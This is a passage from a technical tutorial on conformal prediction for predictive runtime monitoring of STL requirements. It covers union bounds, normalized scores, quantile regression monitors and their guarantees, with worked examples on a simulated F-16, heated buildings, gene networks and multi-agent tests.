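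The robustness of a formula may depend on any of the H states, so every ball must contain its true state. The method therefore divides δ equally among the H steps, giving each ball a failure probability of δ/H. By the *union bound* (Boole's inequality), the probability that at least one ball misses its true state is at most the sum of the individual failure probabilities, H × δ/H = δ.

At each step τ, the new run's error is exchangeable with the K calibration errors at that step, so C(τ) is valid by the usual rank argument. The union bound then combines the H results, regardless of how errors at different steps depend on one another.

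The method next finds the lowest value that each predicate can take at each step. For observed steps the state is known, so this is the actual value h(x(τ)). For future steps, it is the minimum of h over the ball. If the requirement is an altitude of at least 750, this minimum is the forecast altitude minus C(τ) minus 750.

When h is convex, standard optimization software finds the minimum efficiently. Otherwise the engineer can use the lower bound h(x̂(τ)) − L·C(τ), where L is a Lipschitz constant, a limit on how much h changes per unit of distance. Lindemann and colleagues give L = 1 for a requirement that two objects stay at least 0.5 apart. But if the state contains both positions and the ball is Euclidean, L is √2, because both objects can deviate from their forecast positions toward each other.

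The last step combines the predicate values by the ordinary robustness rules, which consist of minimums and maximums. The following altitudes are invented.

| Future step | Forecast altitude | Radius C(τ) | Forecast altitude − 750 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 900 | 10 | 150 | 140 |
| 2 | 840 | 20 | 90 | 70 |
| 3 | 800 | 30 | 50 | 20 |
| 4 | 810 | 45 | 60 | 15 |

The worst-case robustness ρ̄ of "always at least 750" is 15, which occurs at step 4. The forecast altitude is lowest at step 3, but the forecast for step 4 is less certain.

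Raising one of the inputs to a minimum or a maximum never lowers the result. If every predicate is at least as high as its worst-case value, the whole formula is too. Hence

P(ρ ≥ ρ̄) ≥ 1 − δ,

and the monitor certifies a run when ρ̄ is positive. As with the direct method, δ limits the share of all runs that are both certified and violating, not the violation rate among certified runs.

### Why negation reverses the bound

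The argument fails if the formula contains "not". Suppose the forecast altitude is 740 and the radius is 30, so the aircraft is between 710 and 770. The robustness of "at least 750" lies between −40 and 20, and the method records the worst case, −40. The robustness of the negation, "not at least 750", lies between −20 and 40. The ordinary rule for negation flips the sign of the recorded value and gives 40, which is the highest possible value instead of the lowest. A monitor using that value would certify that the aircraft is below 750 when it might be at 770. In general, ρ ≥ ρ̄ implies −ρ ≤ −ρ̄, so negating a lower bound produces an upper bound.

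The engineer solves this by rewriting the formula in *positive normal form*, which has no negations. Each "not" moves inwards until it reaches a predicate, so "not always φ" becomes "eventually not φ", and "not (φ and ψ)" becomes "not φ or not ψ". The engineer then replaces each negated predicate with its opposite. In the example, the new predicate function is 750 minus the altitude, and its minimum over the ball is 750 − 770 = −20, which is correct.

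Every STL formula has such a form, but it is easy to overlook that an implication contains a negation. In *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift*, Zhao, Hoxha and colleagues (2023) require a robot arm to carry a box slowly whenever the box is near a human inspector. They implement this as the equivalent requirement that the box is far from the inspector or moving slowly.

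### The simulated aircraft

The only learned component in the F-16 example is the trajectory predictor, an LSTM with two layers of width 50 that forecasts future altitudes from past ones. The controllers are not learned. An outer control loop contains the logic of the manoeuvre, written as a finite state machine, and sends reference trajectories to an inner loop, where conventional integral controllers make the aircraft follow them. The aircraft has 13 continuous state variables, and the controllers add 3 more.

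Neither method uses information about how the controller works, so the experiment is a fair test of the procedures, but it provides no evidence on how predictable an aircraft flown by a neural network would be. The randomness is also limited. Lindemann and colleagues draw the initial altitude, airspeed, angles and rotation rates at random, but describe no disturbance during the flight like the steering noise of the lane-keeping cars.

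Lindemann and colleagues used 1,520 runs for training, 5,680 for calibration and 100 for testing, with δ = 0.05. At step 230, the monitor predicts whether the altitude will stay at or above 750 for the next 200 steps (two seconds at 100 steps per second). They give this limit in metres, but two later papers using the same simulator give altitudes in feet.

With the direct method, the bound on the robustness error held in 96 of the 100 test runs. The statement "if the monitor certifies the run, then the run satisfies the formula" held in all 100 runs with both methods. As in the lane-keeping tests, these scores are little help in judging which monitor is more useful, because Lindemann and colleagues do not report how many runs either method certified. In their plots of the bounds, the indirect method's values lie further below the true robustness, and they conclude that this method is more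 conservative.

### The data cost of 200 steps

The calibration set is large because the failure probability allowed at each step is small. Dividing δ = 0.05 among H = 200 steps leaves 0.00025 per step. A finite bound at that level needs at least 0.99975 / 0.00025 = 3,999 calibration runs, compared with 19 for the direct method. In general, the number of calibration runs K must be at least H/δ − 1, so the minimum grows in proportion to the horizon. The 200 calibration runs for each lane-keeping controller would support a horizon of only 10 steps, and Lindemann and colleagues tested only the direct method on those cars for lack of data.

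The number of steps also depends on the sampling rate. Recording the same two seconds at 10 steps per second would reduce the horizon to 20 steps and the minimum to 399 runs. But the guarantee would cover the altitude only at those 20 moments, and the aircraft could dip below the limit between them.

With K = 5,680, the rank is ⌈5,681 × 0.99975⌉ = 5,680, so the radius at each step is the largest error in the whole calibration set. One run with an exceptionally bad forecast can therefore set the radius for many steps. Between 3,999 and 7,998 runs, the radius is always the largest error, so adding runs can increase it but never reduce it. Only at 7,999 runs does it become the second-largest error. The extra runs lower the bound on the failure probability to 200/5,681, or 3.5 per cent, but the engineer asked for 5 per cent and would probably have preferred a smaller radius.

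The union bound is also wasteful because, as with repeated checks of one run, failures at neighbouring steps tend to occur together.

### One score for the whole horizon

An engineer can avoid the union bound in the same way as for repeated checks, by giving each run a single score that covers all H steps:

R = max over τ of α(τ) · ‖x(τ) − x̂(τ)‖,

where the α(τ) are positive weights. Let C be the usual conformal bound on R, at the full failure probability δ. The maximum is at most C exactly when every term is at most C, so with probability at least 1 − δ, every state lies within C/α(τ) of its forecast. Exchangeability now enters only once, because each run contributes one score. Nineteen calibration runs are enough for a finite bound at δ = 0.05, whatever the horizon.

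Without the weights, the late errors, which are usually the largest, would determine the radius at every step. A simple choice for α(τ) is 1 divided by the largest error at step τ in a separate set of runs, which puts the errors at all steps on a similar scale. Zhao and colleagues use this normalization, as does the survey by Lindemann and colleagues. The separate runs may be the predictor's training runs, but not the calibration runs. The guarantee holds for any positive weights fixed in advance, so a poor choice makes the balls larger than necessary but doesn't invalidate them.

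### Choosing the weights by optimization

Cleaveland, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Prediction Regions for Time Series using Linear Complementarity Programming*, choose the weights by optimization. They split the calibration runs into two parts. On the first, they look for nonnegative weights that sum to 1 and minimize the 1 − δ quantile of R. If the weights didn't have to sum to 1, the solver could set them all to zero. They prove that if no prediction error is zero, the best weights are all positive, so no step has an infinite radius. They then fix the weights and compute C on the second part.

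The optimization is awkward because it involves both a maximum and a quantile. An exact encoding of the maximum needs a binary variable for every step of every run, to mark which step has the largest weighted error. With 400 runs of 25 steps, that is 10,000 variables. Cleaveland and colleagues show that these variables can be replaced by a requirement that each run's score be at least as large as each of its weighted errors. A solution might then contain a score above the true maximum, but lowering it to the maximum can't raise the quantile, so the optimal value is unchanged.

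The quantile is the solution of a small linear program, which penalizes scores above a trial value by 1 − δ per unit and scores below it by δ per unit, so one optimization sits inside another. Cleaveland and colleagues replace the inner one with the conditions its solution must satisfy. Some of these conditions require the product of two nonnegative variables to be zero, which is known as complementarity and gives the method its name. For pedestrian forecasts over 20 steps, the exact version took 0.525 seconds on average and the simplified version 0.207 seconds, and the two produced almost identical weights.

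In that example, the weights fall from 0.211 at the first step to 0.012 at the twentieth, so the last ball is about 18 times as wide as the first. Because the weights sum to 1 and each radius is C/α(τ), minimizing C also minimizes the harmonic mean of the radii. Small radii dominate this mean, so the optimization favours tight balls at the early steps. But an altitude requirement depends mostly on the radius near the lowest point of the flight, so the weights with the smallest C do not necessarily give the highest bound on robustness.

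The table gives the fraction of test runs in which every state fell inside its ball, for a target of 0.95.

| Test | Steps | Union bound | Simple normalization | Optimized weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F-16 altitude, Cleaveland and colleagues | 25 | 0.993 | not tested | 0.953 |
| Pedestrians, Cleaveland and colleagues | 20 | 0.9945 | not tested | 0.9558 |
| Pedestrians, survey | 20 | 0.994 | 0.946 | 0.946 |

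With the union bound, the balls failed to contain the true states in fewer than 1 per cent of runs, although the engineer had allowed 5 per cent. With a single score, the failure rate is nearly 5 per cent. The single score also gave smaller regions in both tests by Cleaveland and colleagues, who plot the sizes but do not tabulate them. Their F-16 test covers the same kind of ground-avoidance manoeuvre over 2.5 seconds, at 10 steps per second, and repeats the random split of the data 100 times.

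The improvement was larger for pedestrians than for the aircraft. Cleaveland and colleagues attribute this to the tails of the error distributions. With 20 steps, the union bound uses the 99.75 per cent quantile of the errors at each step, whereas a single score uses the 95 per cent quantile of the maximum. Pedestrian forecasts are occasionally very wrong, so a quantile that far into the tail makes the bound much larger. The aircraft's errors have a shorter tail, so the quantiles are closer together.

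Optimizing the weights leaves fewer runs for calibration. For the F-16, Cleaveland and colleagues divided 1,000 runs between the two, using 100, 200 or 400 for the weights. Using more runs for the weights made the regions slightly smaller, but with fewer left for calibration, the standard deviation of coverage across the repetitions rose from 0.77 to 0.95 percentage points. Average coverage was 0.953 in all three cases.

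Whether to optimize the weights depends on the horizon. In the survey's comparison on pedestrians, simple normalization had the same coverage as the optimized weights and took 0.00016 seconds instead of 0.083, but it produced larger regions. According to the survey, optimization time may increase drastically with more steps or more runs, so simple normalization is the safer starting point for a horizon of 200 steps.

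### Why the indirect method stays conservative

A single score removes the need for the union bound, but the indirect method's bounds are still lower than the direct method's. The survey compares the two methods in a newer F-16 test, with starting altitudes around 1,000 feet and speeds around 650 feet per second. The aircraft must never drop below 100 feet, and must fly no faster than 650 feet per second whenever it is below 300 feet. The monitor assesses the flight at step 80, with 70 steps to go, using 700 calibration runs. The original indirect method would have needed 1,399 runs for a finite bound.

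The direct method's coverage in this test was close to the required 95 per cent. With a single normalized score, the indirect method's bound held much more often than that and was visibly looser than the direct bound.

One reason is that the balls allow for errors that don't matter. A forecast 40 feet too low counts as much as one 40 feet too high, although only the second is dangerous for an altitude floor. An error at a step where the aircraft is far above the floor can also enlarge every ball. Such an error affects the direct method's score only if it changes the predicted robustness.

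Another reason is that the method takes the worst case of each predicate separately. For example, the formula "altitude at least 300 or at most 300" is true at every altitude. With a forecast of 300 and a radius of 50, each half has a worst case of −50, so the rule for "or" returns −50. The true minimum is 0, because an aircraft too low for the first half satisfies the second. An exact calculation would minimize the robustness of the whole formula over all the balls together, but according to the survey, this is hard to compute.

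The shape of the region also matters. A ball that covers altitude and speed has one radius for both, so if altitude errors are typically 40 feet, the ball would also include speeds that are off by 40 feet per second, even if speed forecasts are much more accurate. When a run can continue in several distinct ways, a region with several parts fits better than a ball.

Zhao and colleagues offer a version that avoids the ball altogether. Its score is the largest normalized overestimate of any predicate at any future step:

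R = max over π and τ of (ρ̂(π, τ) − ρ(π, τ)) / s(π, τ),

where π runs over the predicates in the formula and s(π, τ) is the largest error for that predicate and step in separate runs. Each predicate then has the lower bound ρ̂(π, τ) − C·s(π, τ), in its own units, and only over-optimistic forecasts increase the score. In their simulated robot-arm task, both this version and the one with normalized balls gave higher bounds than the original indirect method, though both remained more conservative than the direct method. The disadvantage of calibrating predicates is that a formula with a new predicate needs a new calibration, while the balls work for any predicate of the state.

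### Finding the part of the formula at risk

The indirect method gives a looser bound, but it shows where a violation might come from. The forecasts and margins below are invented, but the requirement comes from the survey's F-16 test. Written without its implication, the requirement is that the aircraft must always be at or above 100 feet, and either at or above 300 feet or no faster than 650 feet per second.

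| | Step 100 | Step 110 | Step 120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast altitude (feet) | 420 ± 60 | 330 ± 70 | 280 ± 80 |
| Forecast speed (feet per second) | 655 ± 8 | 652 ± 9 | 638 ± 10 |
| Worst case of "altitude ≥ 100" | 260 | 160 | 100 |
| Worst case of "altitude ≥ 300" | 60 | −40 | −100 |
| Worst case of "speed ≤ 650" | −13 | −11 | 2 |
| Worst case of the requirement at this step | 60 | −11 | 2 |

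The bound for the whole formula is −11, so the monitor doesn't certify the run. The table shows that the problem occurs at step 110, when the aircraft may already be below 300 feet and still flying too fast. Compliance with the 100-foot floor is not in doubt. Slowing down a little earlier would remove the problem, but the value of −11 alone doesn't show this. A negative entry means only that the margins don't rule out a violation, and here the forecast itself satisfies the requirement.

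All the lower bounds hold simultaneously with probability at least 1 − δ, so an engineer can pick out the most worrying entry after seeing the table without weakening the guarantee. The engineer can also check several formulas, including ones written after seeing the forecast. If the balls contain all the true states, the worst-case bound is correct for every formula within the horizon, whereas the direct method's margin covers only the formula it was computed for.

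Lindemann and colleagues suggest using this information to change the plan during the run. This is sensible, but the guarantee applies to the run as it would have continued without the intervention. The calibration runs contain no interventions, so once the aircraft slows down in response to the monitor, its trajectory is no longer exchangeable with them. To get a guarantee for the combined system, the engineer would have to record new calibration runs with the monitor and its interventions switched on.

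## Four stochastic processes: predicting the range of satisfaction from the current state

The monitors for the lane-keeping cars and the F-16 forecast future states and then evaluate the formula on the forecast. The direct method also subtracts the same margin from every prediction, however hard the situation is to predict. *Conformal Quantitative Predictive Monitoring of STL Requirements for Stochastic Processes* (Cairoli, Paoletti and Bortolussi, 2022) presents *quantitative predictive monitoring*, which uses a neural network to predict a range for the robustness of the run directly from the current state, without forecasting future states. The width of the range can vary from state to state.

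### Learning two quantiles

Many runs can follow from one state s, and their robustness values form a distribution. Cairoli and colleagues assume that this distribution depends only on s, not on how the system reached it (the Markov property). An engineer can usually make this true by adding the relevant history to the state. The formula covers the next H steps from s.

For δ = 0.1, the network estimates the 5 per cent quantile ℓ(s) and the 95 per cent quantile u(s) of the distribution of robustness over runs from s. If both estimates were exact, 90 per cent of these runs would have a robustness between ℓ(s) and u(s). The monitor's verdict is "satisfied" if this whole interval lies above zero, "violated" if it all lies below zero, and "uncertain" if it contains zero.

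Each training example pairs a state with the robustness of one run from it, so the data don't contain the quantiles. The network learns them by minimizing the *pinball loss*. For the quantile at level *a*, this loss is *a* times the error when the prediction is too low and 1 − *a* times the error when it is too high. Raising the prediction slightly therefore adds 1 − *a* per unit of increase for each run below it and subtracts *a* for each run above it. These effects balance when a fraction *a* of the runs lies below the prediction, which is the definition of the quantile.

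### One shift for both ends

A trained network only approximates the quantiles, so its raw intervals have no guarantee. *Conformalized quantile regression*, which Romano, Patterson and Candès introduced in 2019, corrects them by replacing [ℓ(s), u(s)] with [ℓ(s) − τ, u(s) + τ].

The nonconformity score is the shift that a run would have needed. Its robustness ρ is at or above the new lower end when τ ≥ ℓ(s) − ρ, and at or below the new upper end when τ ≥ ρ − u(s). Both conditions hold exactly when τ is at least

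R = max(ℓ(s) − ρ, ρ − u(s)).

The corrected interval therefore contains ρ exactly when R ≤ τ. If τ is the usual conformal bound on R, the interval contains ρ with probability at least 1 − δ.

R is the distance from ρ to the nearer end of the predicted interval, positive when ρ lies outside the interval and negative when ρ lies inside. If the network's intervals are too wide, so many runs lie well inside them that the bound is negative, which moves both ends inwards.

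The following ten calibration runs are invented.

| Run | ℓ(s) | u(s) | ρ | ℓ(s) − ρ | ρ − u(s) | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.50 | −0.30 | −0.50 | −0.30 |
| 2 | −0.40 | 0.60 | 0.10 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.80 | −0.30 | −0.10 | −0.10 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 1.30 | 0.90 | −0.80 | −0.40 | −0.40 |
| 5 | −0.80 | −0.20 | −0.40 | −0.40 | −0.20 | −0.20 |
| 6 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.80 | −0.50 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
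| 7 | −0.20 | 1.00 | 0.40 | −0.60 | −0.60 | −0.60 |
| 8 | 0.60 | 1.40 | 0.85 | −0.25 | −0.55 | −0.25 |
| 9 | −0.50 | 0.50 | 0.15 | −0.65 | −0.35 | −0.35 |
| 10 | 0.00 | 0.90 | 0.05 | −0.05 | −0.85 | −0.05 |

For δ = 0.2, the rank is ⌈11 × 0.8⌉ = 9, and the ninth smallest score is −0.05, from run 10, so every interval shrinks by 0.05 at each end. A new state's predicted interval of [−0.03, 0.80] becomes [0.02, 0.75], which changes the verdict from "uncertain" to "satisfied". For δ = 0.1, the rank is 10, so τ is 0.10 and the predicted interval grows to [−0.13, 0.90].

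A negative shift can make a narrow interval empty. At δ = 0.2, for example, the prediction [0.40, 0.48] would become [0.45, 0.43]. This doesn't contradict the guarantee, which is an average over states, but the monitor should report such a state as "uncertain".

The guarantee also limits only the total number of misses, not how they divide between the lower and upper ends. A false certificate requires a miss at the lower end, so an engineer who needs only certificates can train just the lower quantile and use the score ℓ(s) − ρ. This is the direct method with ℓ(s) in place of the predicted robustness ρ̂, and it uses all of δ for over-optimistic predictions.

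### The benchmarks

Cairoli and colleagues tested the method on four simulated processes.

| Process | Source of randomness | Requirement | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anaesthesia delivery | Gaussian disturbance | three patient variables stay in safe ranges for an hour, or one eventually falls below another | rule with one threshold and two input levels |
| Heated tank | pumps and a valve that can stick on or off | liquid level stays in range and temperature below a limit | switching rules at levels of 6 and 8 metres |
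| Heated building with 2, 4 or 8 rooms | temperature disturbance | a room's temperature stays in range | heaters that switch on and off with the temperature |
| Network of 2, 4 or 6 genes | genes that switch on and off at random | a protein count stays below a limit in the second half of the period | none |

None of the four has a learned controller. The only learned component is the quantile network, which has three layers of 20 neurons.

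For a model with n state variables, the researchers sampled 1,000n states for training, 500n for calibration and 100n for testing. They simulated 50 runs from each training and calibration state, and 500 from each test state. For each test state, they used the middle 90 per cent of the robustness values as the reference range. A test state counts as safe if this range lies above zero, unsafe if it lies below, and risky if it contains zero.

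The table gives selected results for δ = 0.1. "Uncertain" is the share of test states that are safe or unsafe but whose predicted interval contains zero. "Falsely safe" is the share that the monitor declared safe although they are unsafe or risky. The last column is the average interval width divided by the average width of the reference range.

| Test | Correct (%) | Uncertain (%) | Falsely safe (%) | Coverage (%) | Relative width |
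|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anaesthesia, "always" | 83.0 | 14.5 | 2.5 | 88.0 | 2.71 |
| Anaesthesia, "eventually" | 95.5 | 3.5 | 1.0 | 91.3 | 2.31 |
| 2 rooms, room 1 | 99.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 90.2 | 1.05 |
| 8 rooms, room 1 | 67.6 | 31.1 | 1.1 | 89.9 | 1.06 |
| 2 genes, gene 1 | 89.5 | 7.0 | 3.5 | 89.9 | 1.09 |
| 6 genes, gene 1 | 91.5 | 7.5 | 1.0 | 90.1 | 1.20 |

Across all the tests, the intervals were on average 34 per cent wider than the reference range. Even a narrow interval can leave the verdict uncertain. In the eight-room building, the intervals for room 1 were only 6 per cent too wide, but 31 per cent of the states were uncertain. Cairoli and colleagues explain that in such cases one end of the reference range lies very close to zero, so a small error is enough to push the interval across zero.

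Calibration changed little in these tests because the raw networks were already close to the target. For anaesthesia with "always", it raised coverage from 87.9 to 88.0 per cent. *Conformal quantitative predictive monitoring of stochastic systems with conditional validity* (Cairoli, Kuipers and colleagues, 2025), an extension that repeats the tests with newly trained networks, reports a larger correction. The new network for anaesthesia with "eventually" was too cautious, with 98.2 per cent coverage. A negative shift of about 0.06 lowered coverage to 89.8 per cent and reduced the average width from 0.448 to 0.320, on data scaled to the range from −1 to 1. But it raised the share of falsely safe states from 0 to 3.5 per cent, because some of the additional errors, which the engineer had permitted, were false certificates.

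### Fifty runs from each state

The scores from the 50 runs at each calibration state are not independent. A model with two variables has 1,000 calibration states and therefore 50,000 scores. Cairoli, Kuipers and colleagues apply the Beta distribution to all 50,000 and conclude that the true coverage lies between 0.896 and 0.903 with 99 per cent confidence. However, if the network's interval is wrong at one state, it is likely to be wrong for many of the 50 runs from that state. In the worst case, the data are equivalent to only 1,000 independent scores, and the range widens to between 0.876 and 0.924.

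The pooled scores are not strictly exchangeable with the new score either, because each calibration run shares its starting state with 49 others, while the new run has its own. Choosing one run at random from each calibration state restores exact exchangeability.

Dependence between runs doesn't explain every result. In the extension's eight-room test, coverage for room 2 was 99.4 per cent even with 4,000 calibration states. Either the calibration and test data differed in some way, or the table contains an error.

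Exchangeability also fails when the monitor follows a single run. The tests sampled states independently, but a running system visits some states more often than others, and each state depends on the one before. Cairoli and colleagues tried the monitor on 20 successive states of a run and found that the intervals followed the robustness well but were slightly too narrow or too wide. An engineer can partly fix this by drawing the calibration states from recorded runs, at the step where the monitor will make its prediction.

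### Run time

A trained network takes only microseconds on a graphics processor to predict one interval. The alternative, Monte Carlo simulation, is to simulate many runs from the current state while the system is operating and compute the quantiles of the results. Cairoli and colleagues don't report how long this would take, but their data-generation times allow a rough estimate. Simulating and scoring 100,000 runs took an hour for two genes and half an hour for two rooms, or about 36 and 18 milliseconds per run. At that rate, the 500 runs used for each reference range would take 18 and 9 seconds, roughly a million times as long as evaluating the network.

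Most of the computation happens in advance. Training took between 30 minutes and 6 hours, and generating the data for the largest models took around 20 hours.

### Combining monitors

Suppose an engineer has one monitor for room 1 and another for room 2, and wants to know whether both rooms will stay in range. Cairoli and colleagues propose two ways to get an interval for the smaller of the two robustness values without training a new network.

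One method takes the union of the two calibrated intervals. The paper states that the union has coverage 1 − δ if each interval does, but the proof uses the formula for the probability that at least one of the two values lies in the union, instead of the probability that the smaller value does. The claim is also false. Suppose both monitors predict the same interval, room 1's value falls below it in 10 per cent of runs, and room 2's value falls below it in a different 10 per cent. The smaller value is then below the union in 20 per cent of runs. In general, the union bound guarantees coverage of at least 1 − 2δ. Coverage in the 2022 experiments was between 89.9 and 94.3 per cent for a target of 90, so the theoretical shortfall didn't appear there.

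Calibrating each monitor at δ/2 restores the guarantee, but there is still no reason to use the union of the two intervals. If both intervals contain their true values, the smaller true value lies between the smaller lower end and the smaller upper end. This range always fits inside one of the two intervals.

The researchers' other proposal applies the same minimums to the uncalibrated quantiles and then computes a new shift from the robustness of the conjunction on the calibration runs. This gives coverage 1 − δ by the ordinary conformal argument. The method needs no new simulations if the engineer has both robustness values for every calibration run. On average, its intervals were 10 per cent wider than the reference range, compared with 12.5 per cent for a network trained on the conjunction and 19 per cent for the union. For "or", the method uses maximums instead of minimums.

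Neither proposal extends to temporal operators. "Eventually both rooms are warm" requires the rooms to be warm at the same moment, but separate intervals for "eventually room 1 is warm" and "eventually room 2 is warm" don't indicate whether those moments coincide.

### Comparison with trajectory predictors

The LSTM for the lane-keeping cars forecasts positions, so a new formula needs only a new calibration. A quantile network learns the robustness of one formula, so a new formula also needs new training, unless it combines earlier formulas with "and", "or" or "not". Unlike the indirect method's balls, the network's interval also doesn't show which part of the formula is at risk.

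The advantage of quantitative predictive monitoring is that its intervals vary in width with the current state. Suppose half of all states are calm, with prediction errors spread evenly between −0.1 and 0.1, and the other half are turbulent, with errors spread evenly between −1 and 1. A single margin must be 0.8 to cover 90 per cent of all runs, and it then covers every run from a calm state but only 80 per cent of those from a turbulent one. Margins of 0.09 and 0.9 would cover 90 per cent in both groups and reduce the average interval width from 1.6 to 0.99. The published experiments compare versions of quantitative predictive monitoring only with one another, so they don't measure how much narrower its intervals are than the direct method's.

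### Why no method can promise coverage at every state

In this example, the single margin satisfies the 90 per cent guarantee even though coverage in turbulent states is only 80 per cent. A quantile network reduces such differences if it has learned the widths well, but the guarantee doesn't depend on that. Calibration adds the same τ in every state, so it can't correct a network whose predicted ranges are too narrow in some states and too wide in others.

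An engineer would prefer *state-conditional coverage*, meaning that for every state s, the interval contains the robustness of at least a fraction 1 − δ of the runs from s. Cairoli and colleagues formulate their problem this way, although their method guarantees only marginal coverage. Vovk, and Lei and Wasserman, proved that no method can usefully guarantee state-conditional coverage without assumptions about the distribution. Any method that achieves it for every possible distribution, using a finite number of recorded runs, produces intervals of infinite expected length at almost every state. The only exceptions are states with a positive probability of occurring exactly, such as the settings of a switch.

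The proof considers a tiny patch of the state space. Suppose there are 1,000 calibration runs, and a new run starts in the patch with probability one in a million. The chance that any calibration run starts there is at most one in a thousand. Suppose a second system behaves identically everywhere else, but all its runs from the patch have a robustness of −50. The calibration data from the two systems would almost always look the same, so the method would return the same interval for both. To be valid for the second system, the interval in the patch must contain −50 with probability at least about 1 − δ. The same argument works for −5,000 or any other value, so the interval must usually contain each of them, which makes its expected length infinite.

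Requiring coverage only within groups above a certain size helps only a little. As with certified runs, an overall failure probability of 0.01 guarantees a failure probability of at most 0.1 in any group that makes up at least a tenth of all runs. Barber and colleagues proved that no distribution-free method that must cover every group of this size can do substantially better than this crude approach, which usually gives very wide intervals.

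The theorem applies to methods that learn from runs recorded elsewhere in the state space, so it does not apply to an accurate simulator that can start from the current state. If a computer simulates 19 runs from that state, they are exchangeable with the real run that follows, so the real robustness is at least the lowest of the 19 with probability at least 0.95. This guarantee holds at every state separately. Simulating 19 runs of the two-gene model would take about 0.7 seconds, which would be acceptable for heating a building but probably not for steering a car.

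### Separate coverage for satisfying and violating runs

Cairoli, Kuipers and colleagues use "conditional validity" in their title to mean two properties. The first, which they call sign-conditional, is coverage that holds separately among the runs that satisfy the formula and the runs that violate it. The second is approximate coverage near each state.

Sign-conditional coverage matters because violations are usually rare, so intervals can miss all of them and still have 90 per cent coverage overall.

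To fix this, the method splits the calibration runs by the sign of their robustness and computes a shift for each group, τ₊ and τ₋. The sign of a new run's robustness is unknown during operation, so the monitor uses both shifts. It returns the union of the positive part of the interval shifted by τ₊ and the negative part of the interval shifted by τ₋. A violating run is exchangeable with the violating calibration runs, so the negative part contains its robustness with probability at least 1 − δ.

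This also limits missed alarms. If the returned set contains the robustness of a violating run, it contains a negative number, and the monitor doesn't certify the run. The monitor therefore certifies at most a fraction δ of violating runs. Luo and colleagues obtained the same kind of guarantee by calibrating on unsafe examples. It has the same drawback, because a finite τ₋ at δ = 0.1 requires at least nine violating calibration runs. For one gene in the four-gene network, one in the six-gene network and one room in the eight-room building, the average width was infinite and every verdict was "uncertain".

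### Calibrating on nearby states

To get approximate coverage near each state, Cairoli, Kuipers and colleagues calculate a new shift for every state the monitor encounters, using only that state's ten nearest neighbours in the calibration set. The shift is larger where the network has been less accurate.

This selection breaks exchangeability, since swapping the new run with a distant calibration run would change which scores are used. The method compensates by lowering the local failure probability. It applies the same local procedure around every calibration point and looks for the highest local failure probability, up to δ, at which at least a fraction 1 − δ of the points would still fall inside their own intervals. If no such probability exists, the interval is infinite. The result again has the average guarantee. The search happens during operation, and in a simple implementation its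 running time grows with the square of the number of calibration points, so this version loses part of the speed advantage.

The paper's equation for the local guarantee, read literally, means coverage of 1 − δ at the exact current state. The impossibility theorem the paper cites rules this out for useful intervals. The paper describes the guarantee as "quasi-conditional", meaning that it holds within a neighbourhood of the state, so it is most reliable where the neighbours are close and behave similarly.

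### Results, including learned controllers

The extension adds a fifth benchmark that does have learned controllers. Several agents move in a plane, each steered by a neural network trained with deep Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning. All but one try to reach a goal without collisions, and the other tries to keep them away from it. The agents' observations are noisy and partial, and their movements are also noisy. The formula requires every pair of agents to keep a safe distance throughout. Generating 200 runs from each of 3,000 starting states took about 15 hours.

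| Test | Calibration | Uncertain (%) | Falsely safe (%) | Coverage (%) | Relative width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heated tank | one shift | 1.0 | 0.0 | 91.6 | 1.06 |
| | by sign | 1.0 | 0.0 | 93.5 | 2.35 |
| | neighbours | 1.0 | 0.0 | 93.5 | 0.89 |
| Anaesthesia, "eventually" | one shift | 0.0 | 3.5 | 89.8 | 1.65 |
| | by sign | 6.5 | 0.0 | 91.1 | 1.64 |
| | neighbours | 1.0 | 0.5 | 90.9 | 1.24 |
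| 8 rooms, room 1 | one shift | 31.8 | 0.0 | 90.6 | 1.04 |
| | by sign | 31.8 | 0.0 | 92.0 | 1.36 |
| | neighbours | 25.0 | 12.8 | 90.5 | 1.04 |
| 3 agents | one shift | 27.0 | 4.0 | 90.8 | 3.12 |
| | by sign | 60.0 | 0.5 | 94.4 | 3.14 |
| | neighbours | 26.0 | 5.5 | 89.6 | 3.02 |
| 4 agents | one shift | 73.5 | 2.5 | 91.8 | 3.59 |
| | by sign | 78.5 | 0.0 | 93.7 | 3.61 |
| | neighbours | 59.5 | 2.5 | 89.8 | 3.55 |

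Calibration by sign nearly eliminated falsely safe verdicts in these tests, but it usually widened the intervals or left more verdicts uncertain. Using neighbours often narrowed the intervals. The researchers also measured coverage at each test state from its 500 simulated runs, and their histograms show fewer states with coverage far from 90 per cent than with a single shift. However, coverage still differed between satisfying and violating runs unless the researchers combined both methods.

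Better local coverage doesn't necessarily make verdicts safer. In the eight-room building, calibrating on neighbours produced false safe verdicts for room 1 in 12.8 per cent of states, while the single shift produced none. Cairoli, Kuipers and colleagues write that wrong predictions stayed below 5 per cent in all configurations, but their table contradicts this.

The intervals for the agents were more than three times as wide as the reference range. With four agents, a single shift gave an uncertain verdict for almost three quarters of the states. The monitor received only the agents' positions, not their velocities or the location of the goal. Two agents a metre apart may be moving together or apart, but the network must return the same interval in both cases. The results therefore don't show that learned controllers are harder to monitor.

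## A vehicle at a crossroads: a separate interval for each mode

Quantitative predictive monitoring returns one robustness interval for each state. This is enough when all runs from a state are variations on the same behaviour. But a vehicle approaching a crossroads may turn left, go straight on or turn right, and a right turn may take it the wrong way down a one-way street. Each of these manoeuvres is a *mode*, one of several qualitatively different ways a run can continue. *Conformal Predictive Monitoring for Multi-Modal Scenarios* (Cairoli, Bortolussi and colleagues, 2025) presents GenQPM, a monitor that returns a separate interval for each mode.

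### How one interval hides a mode

Suppose the vehicle must not turn right, and the runs from its current state divide as follows. The numbers are invented, and robustness is spread evenly over each range.

| Mode | Share of runs | Robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 45% | 4 to 8 |
| Straight on | 45% | 5 to 7 |
| Right | 10% | −8 to −6 |

For δ = 0.1, a monitor that uses the exact 5 and 95 per cent quantiles returns the interval from −7 to 7.56. This interval contains zero, so the verdict is "uncertain", even though every run either satisfies the requirement by at least 4 or violates it by at least 6. Most of the interval lies between −6 and 4, where no run ends up. More training or more calibration data wouldn't help, because the quantiles are already exact.

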